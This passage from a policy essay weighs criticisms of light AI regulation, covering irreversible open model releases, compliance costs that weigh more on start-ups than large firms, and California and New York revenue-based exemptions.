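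Critics of light measures also think that options are closing while governments collect evidence. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to keep as many long-term options as it can without restricting the pace of AI progress. It isn't clear that this is possible. Once a developer publishes a capable model for download, it can't be recalled, and a model that millions of businesses depend on becomes harder to switch off every year. But a halt could close options too, for example if less careful developers elsewhere took the lead. Supporters of light measures can partly answer this complaint by giving each measure a review date and a trigger for stronger rules.

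Other critics think even these light measures are too burdensome. Each reporting requirement may be reasonable on its own, but a company that has to satisfy several states, a federal agency and the EU may spend more on reporting than on safety. Such duties also favour large firms. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 20% for one with $10 million. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that leading developers have already promised to take even the most burdensome measures on their list. This is a good answer to concerns about companies like OpenAI or Google, but it doesn't address the burden on start-ups.

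California and New York exempt developers below $500 million in revenue from the main duties in their AI laws. The exemption protects small firms, but it also applies to a small developer that publishes a dangerous model. Governments could narrow that gap by asking small developers only for a short incident report and by accepting one another's forms.
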